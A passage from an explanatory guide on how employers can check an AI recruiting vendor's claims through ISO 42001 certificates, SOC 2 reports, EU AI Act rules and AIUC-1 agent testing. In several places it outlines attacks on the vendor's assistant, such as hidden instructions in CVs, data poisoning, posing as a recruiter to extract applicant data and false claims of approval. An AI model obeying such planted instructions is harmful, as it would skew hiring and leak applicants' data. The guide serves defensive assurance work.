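- Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* names Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Anthropic (2025) announced certification of its "AI management system" without naming any products. It refers readers to its online Trust Center for the certificate.

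Google Cloud's statement that its products "are certified" is misleading, because the certificate applies to the management system behind them. None of these descriptions lists the risks the company assessed. Microsoft's customers know that Copilot is in scope, but they would need the audit report or the statement of applicability to learn how Microsoft dealt with, say, bias in summaries of job interviews.

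A supplier's certificate does not cover its customers. If the recruiting vendor rents its language model through Bedrock, AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, but not the vendor's assistant. Nor is it evidence of how another company trained the model. Microsoft likewise tells customers who want certification to hire an assessor for their own organisation and use of Copilot.

### A certificate that leaves out the screening

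Imagine that the recruiting vendor's brochure now carries the line "Our AI is ISO 42001 certified". An employer asks for the certificate and finds this scope:

> The AI management system for the design, development, hosting and support of the applicant chat assistant by the Engineering and Customer Support teams at head office. Statement of applicability version 1.3.

The certificate covers the chat window but not the model that ranks applicants. A separate data science team in another city builds that model, and the certificate lists neither the team nor the city. Even if the auditors did excellent work on the chat window, the employer has no assurance about how the vendor tests the ranking, who approves a new version or what happens when an applicant complains about a low rank, although the ranking is probably why the employer wanted a certificate.

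A company can legitimately certify only one part of its business, for example because it wants to start with a simple product or bought the ranking team only last year. The certifier should still have looked at the boundary of the certified part. If the chat window passes applicants' answers to the ranking model, the rules require the vendor to include that connection in its risk assessment. The vendor might then check that the answers arrive intact, without anyone examining what the ranking model does with them.

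The brochure is harder to defend, because a certified company must not imply that its certificate covers activities outside the scope or that the certifier has approved a product. The employer can report the line to the certifier, which has to act on misleading claims and can withdraw the certificate if necessary.

Other hiring vendors show that a wider scope is possible. Fountain says its certificate covers Anna, an AI agent that screens and evaluates candidates. Greenhouse (2026) says its certificate covers all its AI features, including the one that matches applicants to jobs. These are the companies' own summaries, so a buyer should compare them with the certificates.

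The employer could ask the recruiting vendor to have the ranking model added to the certificate's scope. The certifier would review the request and decide what further auditing it needs, which might be done during the next surveillance visit. An employer that has to sign before the scope is widened could put a deadline for the change in the contract, along with a right to leave if the vendor misses it.

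### "Aligned with" the standard

Some vendors say they developed their AI "in alignment with ISO/IEC 42001". They may have met every requirement, or they may have only copied a few headings from the standard into a policy. Vendors can make this claim without any outside check, and a certifier cannot suspend it as it could a certificate.

An independent assessment can support a company's claim that its programme is "aligned" with a framework. In June 2025, Workday (2025), which sells personnel software, announced an ISO 42001 certification and an independent attestation that its programme aligned with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A reader of such an attestation needs to know which parts of the framework the assessor examined. Workday also calls the two documents "accreditations", though accreditation bodies accredit certifiers, not software companies.

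A buyer can check whether a vendor is certified by asking for its certificate number. A vendor still preparing for certification might reasonably offer its latest internal audit report and the date of its stage 1 audit.

### What certification adds

To be certified, a vendor must write down how it releases a new version, and an outside auditor checks whether staff follow that procedure. The procedure is then less likely to be lost when the engineer who invented it leaves. The vendor must also assign responsibilities to named people, so an employer with a problem can find out whose job it is to fix it.

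The annual visits may be worth more than the first audit. Small companies put off work such as reviewing old incidents when a customer is waiting for a new feature. A vendor that expects an auditor in March has a reason to finish that work by February. The auditor will also check whether the vendor corrected the previous year's faults. The programme's owner can cite the coming visit when a sales director wants to skip a step.

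Certification is an improvement on a page of principles. It gives the employer some reason to believe the vendor's first claim, that it governs AI responsibly, as long as the certificate's scope covers the right product.

### What the auditors never have to test

A company can get the certificate without its AI reaching any particular level of safety, accuracy or fairness. In *Understanding ISO 42001*, Manimbo (2026) writes that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". He leads the AI certification business at Schellman, which certified both AWS and Anthropic, so he has no obvious reason to play down what the certificate shows.

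Auditors look at results to some extent. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its management system. The company sets these objectives, which can concern an AI system's behaviour. If the vendor allows 10 successful manipulations in 100 doctored CVs, the auditors could question whether that limit is sensible given the vendor's own risk assessment, but the standard contains no figure they could use to overrule it.

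The same caution applies to an audit without findings. AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 audit also found no nonconformities, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. In both cases, the auditors found no departure from the requirements in the evidence they sampled. A buyer cannot learn from these results how often either company's AI gives a harmful answer.

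Certifiers sometimes state on the certificate the limits of what it assures. On a quality management certificate issued to Google under a different ISO standard, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", citing the limits of sample-based assessment.

Certifying an AI product is a separate exercise, covered by another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows a product certifier to use an existing management system certificate to avoid repeating the same checks, but the certifier would still have to assess the product.

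### Why the certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act

Greenhouse tells customers that its certification supports them in meeting new rules such as the EU's AI Act. The claim is partly fair, because the Act also requires companies to manage risks, keep records and run a quality management system. However, NABCB's checklist includes a note that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor checks that the vendor has a way to identify and meet its legal duties, but does not decide whether the assistant is lawful.

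The AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before selling such a system in the EU, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that particular system against the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must define measures and thresholds beforehand and test the system against them. The Act does not set the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose, and a regulator can challenge them.

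The provider of a recruitment system does this assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

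Outside bodies are more involved in assessing some other systems. A company that sells certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition software, can assess them itself only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an assessment by an independent "notified body", which a national authority has approved for the task. AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

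A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ISO and IEC finished 42001 before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and wrote it for organisations worldwide. A vendor that says its certificate creates this presumption should be able to show the entry in the Journal.

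In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and the other uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules. The recruiting vendor can therefore sell its assistant in the EU today without a conformity assessment, whether or not it has an ISO certificate. An employer signing a three-year contract now will still be using the assistant when the duties begin. It should ask for a date by which the vendor will deliver the declaration of conformity, and make sure the declaration covers the ranking model.

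## Obtaining a report on privacy and security controls

The recruiting vendor's second claim is that it protects applicants' data, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides little evidence of that. American customers usually ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, an accountant's attestation on controls over data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports.

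*SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a guide by the vendor Nexurion, points out that there is no SOC 2 certificate, badge or public register. A brochure that reads "SOC 2 certified" is therefore wrong, and an employer has to read the report itself, which vendors normally share under a confidentiality agreement. Some vendors also publish a shorter SOC 3 report, which leaves out the auditor's tests and their results.

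### What the vendor writes

The vendor starts by choosing what the auditor will cover. The AICPA groups its requirements, the Trust Services Criteria, into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report includes security, and the rest are optional. Praetorian, a cybersecurity company, obtained a report on the year to July 2024 that covers security alone. If the recruiting vendor did the same, the auditor would check whether an intruder or a curious employee could open applicants' files. It is mainly the privacy category that covers whether the vendor uses those files for purposes the applicants never agreed to, so an employer should first check which categories the report includes.

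The vendor's managers then describe the system's software, servers, staff and data, and the promises the company has made to its customers. Under the AICPA's description criteria, they must also disclose any incident that caused a significant failure to keep those promises. They list what customers have to do for themselves, such as closing a recruiter's account when the recruiter leaves.

The managers also sign an assertion, usually a page or two long, that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria. The auditor gives an opinion on the same points.

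The criteria leave the choice of controls to the company. One vendor might keep unauthorised people out of applicants' files by requiring a manager's approval for each new account, while another might review all accounts every month. Under the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), suitable controls give a company reasonable assurance of achieving its objectives, and those objectives depend heavily on what the company has promised. An auditor can check whether a vendor that promises to delete CVs after a year does so, but may have no ground for objecting to ten-year-old CVs if the vendor has promised nothing about deletion.

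Most companies also leave their suppliers' controls out of the examination, which accountants call the "carve-out" method. The employer then needs the suppliers' own SOC 2 reports to learn about those controls. Praetorian relies on an outside company for its data centre, and the recruiting vendor relies on a cloud host and on the developer of its language model.

### Type 1 and Type 2

In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed at one date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period of three to twelve months, according to Nexurion.

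Suppose the vendor's support staff may open an applicant's file only when an employer has asked for help, and must enter the request number. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor might read the rule, look at the screen that asks for the number and watch one employee use it. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the auditor would pick file openings from those six months and ask to see the request behind each one. The auditor cannot rely only on asking the support manager whether staff follow the rule.

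A Type 1 report is reasonable for a young company with no history to examine. The employer should ask when the Type 2 report will follow and put the date in the contract. Even a Type 2 report is out of date when it arrives, because the auditor needs some weeks to write it. Vendors often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed. The vendor writes this letter itself, so it is a first-party check.

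### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors rarely check every instance of a control. Suppose support staff opened 2,000 files during the period. The auditor picks 25 of them at random, a common sample size for something that happens many times a day, and finds a request for each one.

Now suppose that staff actually broke the rule 5% of the time, so that they opened 100 files without a request. Each opening in the sample has a 95% chance of being in order. The chance that all 25 are in order is 0.95^25, or about 28%. If staff broke the rule 10% of the time, the chance is 0.90^25, or about 7%. Larger samples do better:

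| True failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure in 25 checks | In 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

A clean sample of 25 is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 11%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. It is weak evidence that the rate is below 5%, because at a 5% rate the auditor would need to check 59 openings to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

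This arithmetic assumes the sample is small compared with the total. If staff had opened only 40 files, two of them without a request, a check of 25 would miss both about 13% of the time.

It also assumes that the list of openings is complete. The vendor supplies that list, and an engineer who copies files straight from the database will not appear in a log of what support staff opened. A good auditor therefore checks how the vendor produced the list before sampling from it.

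When software carries out a control, auditors often test a single case and then check that nobody changed the software during the period. This is sensible for a screen that won't open a file without a request number, because it behaves the same way every time. It is a poor test of a language model, which can respond differently to the same question. If the chat window refuses once to reveal another applicant's salary, the auditor still has little evidence that it will refuse on later attempts.

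### Exceptions and the opinion

If the auditor finds two file openings without a request, each is an exception, meaning the control did not work as the vendor described. The auditor records each exception next to the test that uncovered it, looks into the cause, and may enlarge the sample. The auditor also considers whether another control limited the harm. For example, the security manager may review all file openings every Friday and have already caught both.

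The opinion comes in four forms. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the auditor agrees with the managers on every point that matters. A qualified opinion means the auditor agrees except on a particular problem, and an adverse opinion means the problems are too serious and widespread to treat as exceptions. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually for lack of evidence.

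In these opinions, "reasonable assurance" is a technical term for a level of assurance that accountants rank above limited assurance but below certainty. The controls give the company reasonable assurance that it keeps its promises, and the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls do this. "In all material respects" means that any remaining errors or omissions are too small to be likely to change the decisions of people who rely on the report.

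A report can therefore contain both a clean opinion and several exceptions. The auditor may have considered the two file openings immaterial to customers in general, but they would matter to an employer that handles applications from people in witness protection. Employers should read the test results as well as the opinion. Vendors often respond to the exceptions in a section at the back, which the auditor has not examined.

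### What the criteria ask about AI

None of the 61 Trust Services Criteria is specific to AI, but several apply to it. The criterion on changes to software should cover the switch to a new language model, and another requires the company to manage the risks from its suppliers. The processing integrity category concerns whether a system's output is complete and accurate, although the vendor would first have to define what counts as an accurate ranking.

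Below each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", matters that the company and the auditor may want to consider. The AICPA last revised these in 2022 and left the criteria unchanged, according to EY (2022). Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as the company and its auditor determine that the controls materially meet the criteria.

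This leaves much to judgement. One recruiting vendor might list hidden instructions in CVs as a security threat and have its auditor test the defences, while another might never mention them, and both could receive clean opinions. The accounting firm KPMG notes that AI can also matter when a company uses it to operate a control. If the recruiting vendor used an AI model to review the file openings every Friday, the auditor would need to know how often that model misses one.

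The AICPA has proposed filling some of these gaps. A draft revision of the criteria, which it announced on 28 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would merge overlapping criteria and add others where the AICPA sees a need. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that new points of focus cover these subjects:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
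- prompt manipulation, which includes the white text in a CV
- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data
- the management of training data
- disclosure that an output comes from AI
- the risks of automated decisions

The AICPA will accept comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. An employer could still receive a report under the old criteria well into 2028. If points of focus remain optional, a vendor could leave out some AI subjects even under the new criteria. An employer that cares about prompt manipulation should ask which of the vendor's controls address it and how the auditor tested them.

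On 17 November, the AICPA opened a second consultation, on the criteria for describing a company's system (AICPA, 2026). This could matter as much to buyers of AI, who depend on the description to learn which models a product contains and where their data goes. The AICPA has a separate joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for testing AI products themselves (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

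### Testing the claim "We never train on applicants' data"

Many employers will want to know whether the vendor uses applicants' data to train AI. The vendor says it never does, but that could mean only that the frontier developer does not train its general-purpose model on the CVs the vendor sends it. The vendor's own data scientists might still be tuning the ranking model on recruiters' past decisions, or training on CVs that they no longer regard as applicants' data because the names have been removed.

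The employer should ask the vendor to put a more exact promise in the contract and in the system description, for example:

> We do not use applications, chat messages or recruiters' decisions, with or without names, to train or tune any model. We do not allow our suppliers to do so.

If the vendor also includes the privacy category, the auditor can judge its controls against that promise, because the privacy criteria require a company to limit its use of personal information to the purposes it has stated. These are some controls that would support the promise, and the evidence an auditor could examine:

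| Route into training | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's ranking model | Someone outside the data science team approves the data for each training run | The log of all training runs, the approvals and the datasets |
| Copies of the live database | Data scientists cannot read the database, and every export needs approval | Account permissions, changes to them during the period, and the export log |
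| The rented language model | The contract forbids training on the vendor's data, and the account settings match | The contract, the history of the settings and the developer's own SOC 2 report |
| Error reports and recruiters' feedback | Software removes applicants' text before saving them | A sample of the saved reports |

Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends keeping traceable records of data flows and model changes, which an auditor would need for most of these checks. It is better for the auditor to start with the ranking model that employers are using, find the training run that produced it, and search the dataset for real applicants. An auditor who starts with the approval forms will find only the runs that somebody asked permission for.

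Testers could add evidence from the system's behaviour. The vendor could put a few invented applicants into the live database, each with an unusual phrase in the CV, such as the name of a made-up prize. Some months later, the testers would search the training data for these phrases and try to get the models to repeat them. A match would almost certainly prove the claim false. Finding no match in the models' answers would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since a model can learn from a document without being able to reproduce it.

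SOC 2 does not require this experiment, and the vendor cannot inspect the frontier developer's training data. For the rented model, the employer has to rely on the contract and on whatever the developer's auditor examined.

### PwC's clean opinion on Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments in the 2010s show that a clean opinion can mean something very different from what users would expect. Like SOC 2 reports, they combined a management assertion with an accountant's opinion on controls.

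In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and obtain an independent assessment of it within 180 days, then every two years for 20 years, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When the FTC announced the settlement, its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said it would ensure that Facebook's innovation did not come at the expense of privacy. The campaign group Public Knowledge quoted that promise back at the agency in 2018.

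Facebook hired PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, to carry out the assessments. In the first, PwC found that Facebook's programme met or exceeded the order's requirements. In the third, which covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. The privacy group EPIC, one of the organisations whose complaints had led to the FTC case, obtained a redacted copy in April 2018.

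By then the public knew about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had built a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people took it, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app also collect data about their friends. In 2014, before PwC's period began, Cambridge Analytica got data from Kogan on as many as 87 million users.

Facebook had learned of the transfer by December 2015, ten months into the period, when *The Guardian* published an article about it. The company banned the app and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data. It did not inform the affected users or the FTC. The affair became widely known only in March 2018, when journalists published the account of a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

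Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate in April 2018 that the company had considered the case closed once Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data. He called this a mistake. Facebook had accepted the suspected firm's word without checking it. After PwC's assessment came out, Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said the company remained strongly committed to protecting people's information.

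### Why the opinion could be clean

The FTC's order set general requirements for Facebook's privacy programme, but Facebook chose the controls and described the programme in its management assertion. PwC based its opinion on the programme as Facebook described it, and judged whether those controls were working.

By that standard, the Cambridge Analytica affair might not count as a failure. If a control requires Facebook to act against apps that break its rules, Facebook met that requirement when it banned Kogan's app. An assessor could fault the company for not verifying the deletion of data or not informing users only if the control also required those steps.

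IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, from an assessment, which certifies that the company meets a standard it set itself. According to IAPP, PwC appeared to concede to *The New York Times* that this difference matters. The privacy consultant Bob Gellman had warned the FTC, in comments on a similar order against Uber, that an assessment "can be worthless" if the company has too much control over it.

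The law professor Chris Hoofnagle had made a related criticism in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, arguing that policymakers mistook these assessments for formal audits, which allowed both the FTC and the companies to present them as an effective tool. Megan Gray, who had worked at the FTC, gave the most detailed critique in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018). Unlike the IAPP, she classed an attestation as a type of audit, but she identified the same weakness, its reliance on the company's assertions. She also criticised Google's assessments, and later worked for DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine.

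According to Gizmodo, Gray's most drastic recommendation was that the FTC stop relying on companies' attestations. Failing that, she wanted the FTC to tell assessors in more detail what to cover. Assessors would map how consumers' data moves through a company's systems and analyse any violations of the order during the period under review. Either task would have given PwC a reason to ask what had happened to the data that left Facebook through apps.

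Redactions made the assessments even harder to judge. When Facebook released an early assessment, it said the redacted part contained trade secrets and did not alter the findings. In November 2018, *The New York Times* reported on a passage missing from the FTC's public copy of the 2013 assessment. In it, PwC had examined Facebook's data-sharing partnerships with two device makers and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether they followed its rules. PwC's overall conclusion was still favourable, and a reader with only the public copy could not have known about the exception.

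SOC 2 is stronger than these assessments in two ways. The AICPA writes the criteria, and managers must disclose incidents in which the company significantly failed to keep its promises. But the company words those promises and chooses the controls, and its managers are the first to judge whether an incident was significant. An employer should therefore ask the recruiting vendor to list all privacy incidents during the period, including those it considered minor, and to say which ones it told the auditor about.

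### What the FTC changed

In July 2019, the FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty. On the same day, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, announced that Facebook would pay $100 million for misleading investors. Facebook had told them that its users' data might be misused when it already knew that this had happened.

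A court approved the FTC's new order in April 2020. The assessor now has to gather facts, choose samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. The FTC approves the assessor and can have it removed. Facebook must tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days about any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying.

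The first assessment under this order, from July 2021, covered about six months. The FTC said in a May 2023 legal filing that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. The FTC was using the assessment to argue for tighter restrictions, so its summary may be harsher than the assessor's own. Facebook's parent company, Meta, rejected the FTC's case as a political stunt.

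Facebook devoted far more staff and money to privacy in 2021 than in 2017, yet it received a worse result. This may be partly because the new order demanded more of the company. But the order also changed how the assessor worked, so it is hard to treat the clean opinion of 2017 as evidence that the earlier programme was better.

An employer can use some of these terms in its contract with the recruiting vendor. It could require the vendor to report any incident involving applicants' data within a fixed number of days, with a copy to the auditor. It could also ask that the auditor, not the vendor, choose which file openings and training runs to examine.

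## Having the product itself tested

An employer could have the recruiting vendor's ISO certificate and SOC 2 report and still not know whether white text in a CV fools the assistant, because the auditors mainly examine how the vendor works. The vendor's third claim is that the assistant resists manipulation, and testing that claim requires someone to attack the assistant.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, is built around such attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes it, is an American start-up that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building the insurance, audits and certification that businesses need before they use agents.

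### What AIUC-1 requires

The 15 July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The full list is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls under these requirements, half mandatory and half optional. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, holds the certificate and advises AIUC on the requirements for voice.

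Some requirements concern documents, such as a plan for what to do after a harmful answer. Others concern safeguards in the product, such as a filter on what users type. Six call for outside tests at least every three months. The tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the product's purpose, risks specific to the customer, invented facts, and misuse of the other software an agent can operate.

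For the recruiting assistant, the work might look like this:

| Risk | Evidence an auditor could read | Attack a tester could try |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant manipulates the ranking | Settings of the input filter and the log of blocked CVs | CVs with hidden instructions |
| The chat window reveals another applicant's data | Access settings that keep employers' data apart | Questions from someone posing as a recruiter |
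| The assistant sends an interview invitation without permission | The list of permitted actions and the log of invitations | Messages claiming that the hiring manager has agreed |
| The assistant invents facts about a job | Rules that tie answers to the job advertisement | Questions the advertisement does not answer |

The settings show what the vendor meant to allow, and the logs show what happened with ordinary users. The attacks add evidence of what happens when somebody tries to break the rules. An employer could also ask whether anyone read the source code, because a fault in the code can let scanned CVs bypass a filter even when the settings screen shows that it is on.

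AIUC-1 is much less help with the vendor's fourth claim, that its screening is not biased. The standard treats bias as one kind of harmful output and suggests tests such as ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Such a test can catch an insulting answer, but an assistant could be polite to every applicant and still rank women lower, which only a comparison of selection rates would reveal.

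The society requirements concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The main evidence for meeting them is the frontier developer's own test results, which the vendor merely passes on. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, because documents alone can satisfy some of them.

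Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. The vendor could submit the chat window and leave out the ranking model, as it did for its ISO certificate. AIUC did define the term in a proposal to the Financial Stability Board, as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. A ranking model that only sorts a list might not meet that definition, even though its mistakes affect who gets an interview. A useful scope statement names the agent, the model versions, the data it receives and the software it can operate.

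### From the first meeting to the certificate

Certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, which in February 2026 became the first audit firm to receive AIUC's accreditation. The work runs in this order:

1. The vendor and its assessors agree on which agent to examine.
2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the requirements and identify the gaps.
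3. AIUC's staff work with the vendor to close them.
4. AIUC attacks the live product.
5. An outside audit firm examines the evidence for the controls.
6. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC and Schellman (2026) both give that job to AIUC.

The certificate lasts 12 months, after which the audit firm returns. AIUC repeats its attacks every quarter, and Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

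A company that builds its agent on a certified platform can get the agent certified faster. ElevenLabs tells customers that they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. A buyer should find out what the remaining requirements covered, because the platform's owner cannot know in advance which customer records an agent will be able to open or what the company using it will tell it to do.

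### The pass mark is not public

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Limebear writes that the agents demonstrated robustness, but doesn't say how many tests they failed or how many failures AIUC allows. The requirements AIUC published in July 2026 contain no pass mark either. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, has the line "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't", which could mean passing all of them or only enough of them.

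A pass rate of 99% on 5,835 tests would mean 58 failures. Few employers would mind if these were clumsy answers about parking, but the vendor should not be selling the assistant if it disclosed applicants' home addresses 58 times. Certified companies receive a report with pass and fail rates for each category, which the vendor can show an employer. The vendor should also be able to say what the limits were and whether AIUC set them before the tests.

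Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the aim of testing as showing that a vendor's controls withstood an attack, or that the vendor fixed the weakness and repeated the test. Mindgard, which sells testing software, found no published procedure for what happens to a certificate after a failed quarterly test.

Letting vendors repair faults makes sense, since testing is largely meant to find them. But engineers may adjust the filter just enough to block the exact prompts that got through. The product would then pass a retest with the same prompts, even though slightly different wording might still get past the filter. The tester should therefore write new prompts for the retest.

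### The joint offering with the AICPA

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification in October 2026. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

The combination is useful because an employer would otherwise have to obtain two reports and work out how they fit together. An accountant can check which of the vendor's staff may open an applicant's file, and a tester can check whether a stranger can get the file's contents through the chat window.

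It still has to check that both parts cover the same product at about the same time. The SOC 2 part might cover January to June, while the attacks took place in September on a version that did not exist in June. It also needs the pass mark and the list of failures, because the AICPA's name is no substitute for them.

### One company in several roles

AIUC does several jobs that ISO's system gives to separate organisations:

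| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Accredits the auditors | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB | AIUC |
| Helps the vendor fix gaps | Not the certifier, which must stay independent | AIUC |
| Examines the controls | The certifier | An accredited audit firm |
| Attacks the product | Nobody | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
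| Arranges insurance linked to the certificate | Nobody | AIUC |

The audit firms are separate companies, but they need AIUC's approval. Coalfire (2026) and Sensiba have announced provisional accreditation, and BSI audits operational controls for the scheme, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The vendor chooses its auditor, so a firm known for quick, easy audits may win more clients. Zeltser says this problem has already damaged trust in SOC 2.

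Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC fails a vendor, it may lose a certification client and a possible insurance customer. It also tests safeguards that its own staff helped the vendor improve.

Zeltser compares this with credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

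AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because their insurance business suffers if they certify a faulty agent and it causes losses. Lawsuits aside, an ordinary auditor keeps the same fee even if the client's product later fails. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose their own capital if they underestimated an AI developer's risks.

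The reply is much stronger if the tester pays the claims, but AIUC apparently does not. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, while a partner issues them and pays the claims. Mindgard names the insurer Beazley as one such partner. AIUC earns a commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the recruiting vendor pays a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps $15,000, and then makes a $2 million claim. The insurer pays the claim, while AIUC might lose a bonus and some future commission. The insurer has a much stronger reason to be careful than AIUC does, so a buyer would learn more from hearing that the insurer had examined the tests itself.

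Insurance also puts pressure on AIUC only over losses that lead to claims. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks. If a qualified applicant drops to 300th place because other applicants hid instructions in their CVs, she will probably never find out, so nobody will make a claim. AIUC sells certification and insurance separately, so some certified companies may have no policy.

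The largest losses may be uninsurable. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). That risk is remote for a recruiting vendor, but less so for the developer whose model the vendor uses.

AIUC does take outside advice. KPMG, which holds a certificate for one of its own AI products, says AIUC's consortium includes more than 250 security leaders. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can give many institutions the same false confidence. If the recruiting vendor has bought a policy, the employer can count that as modest evidence in the vendor's favour, after checking the exclusions and the maximum payout.

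### What no failures in 5,000 attacks shows

Suppose AIUC attacks the assistant 5,000 times and it resists every time. As with the auditor's clean sample of 25 file openings, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound, p, is the highest rate that n clean, independent trials leave plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

With 5,000 trials, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, compared with about 11% for the auditor's sample. But if the assistant holds 100,000 conversations a day and the same rate applies to those conversations, the bound still allows up to 60 failures a day.

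The bound for a single risk is weaker. A category with 417 clean tests, the average for ElevenLabs, has an upper bound of about 0.7%. An employer worried about leaks of personal data should use the number of tests for leaks, not the total in the brochure.

The trials are also unlikely to be independent. Mindgard explains that a library of more than 5,000 scenarios can contain many versions of the same attack. A tester might type an instruction into the chat window, hide it in a document and translate it into Polish. Suppose there are 50 attacks with 100 variants each, and the assistant resists either all the variants of an attack or none. Testing 100 variants then reveals no more than testing one, so the effective sample is 50 and the upper bound is about 5.8%.

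Most tests will fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation for the effective sample is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 attacks and 100 variants of each, all of them unsuccessful, it gives:
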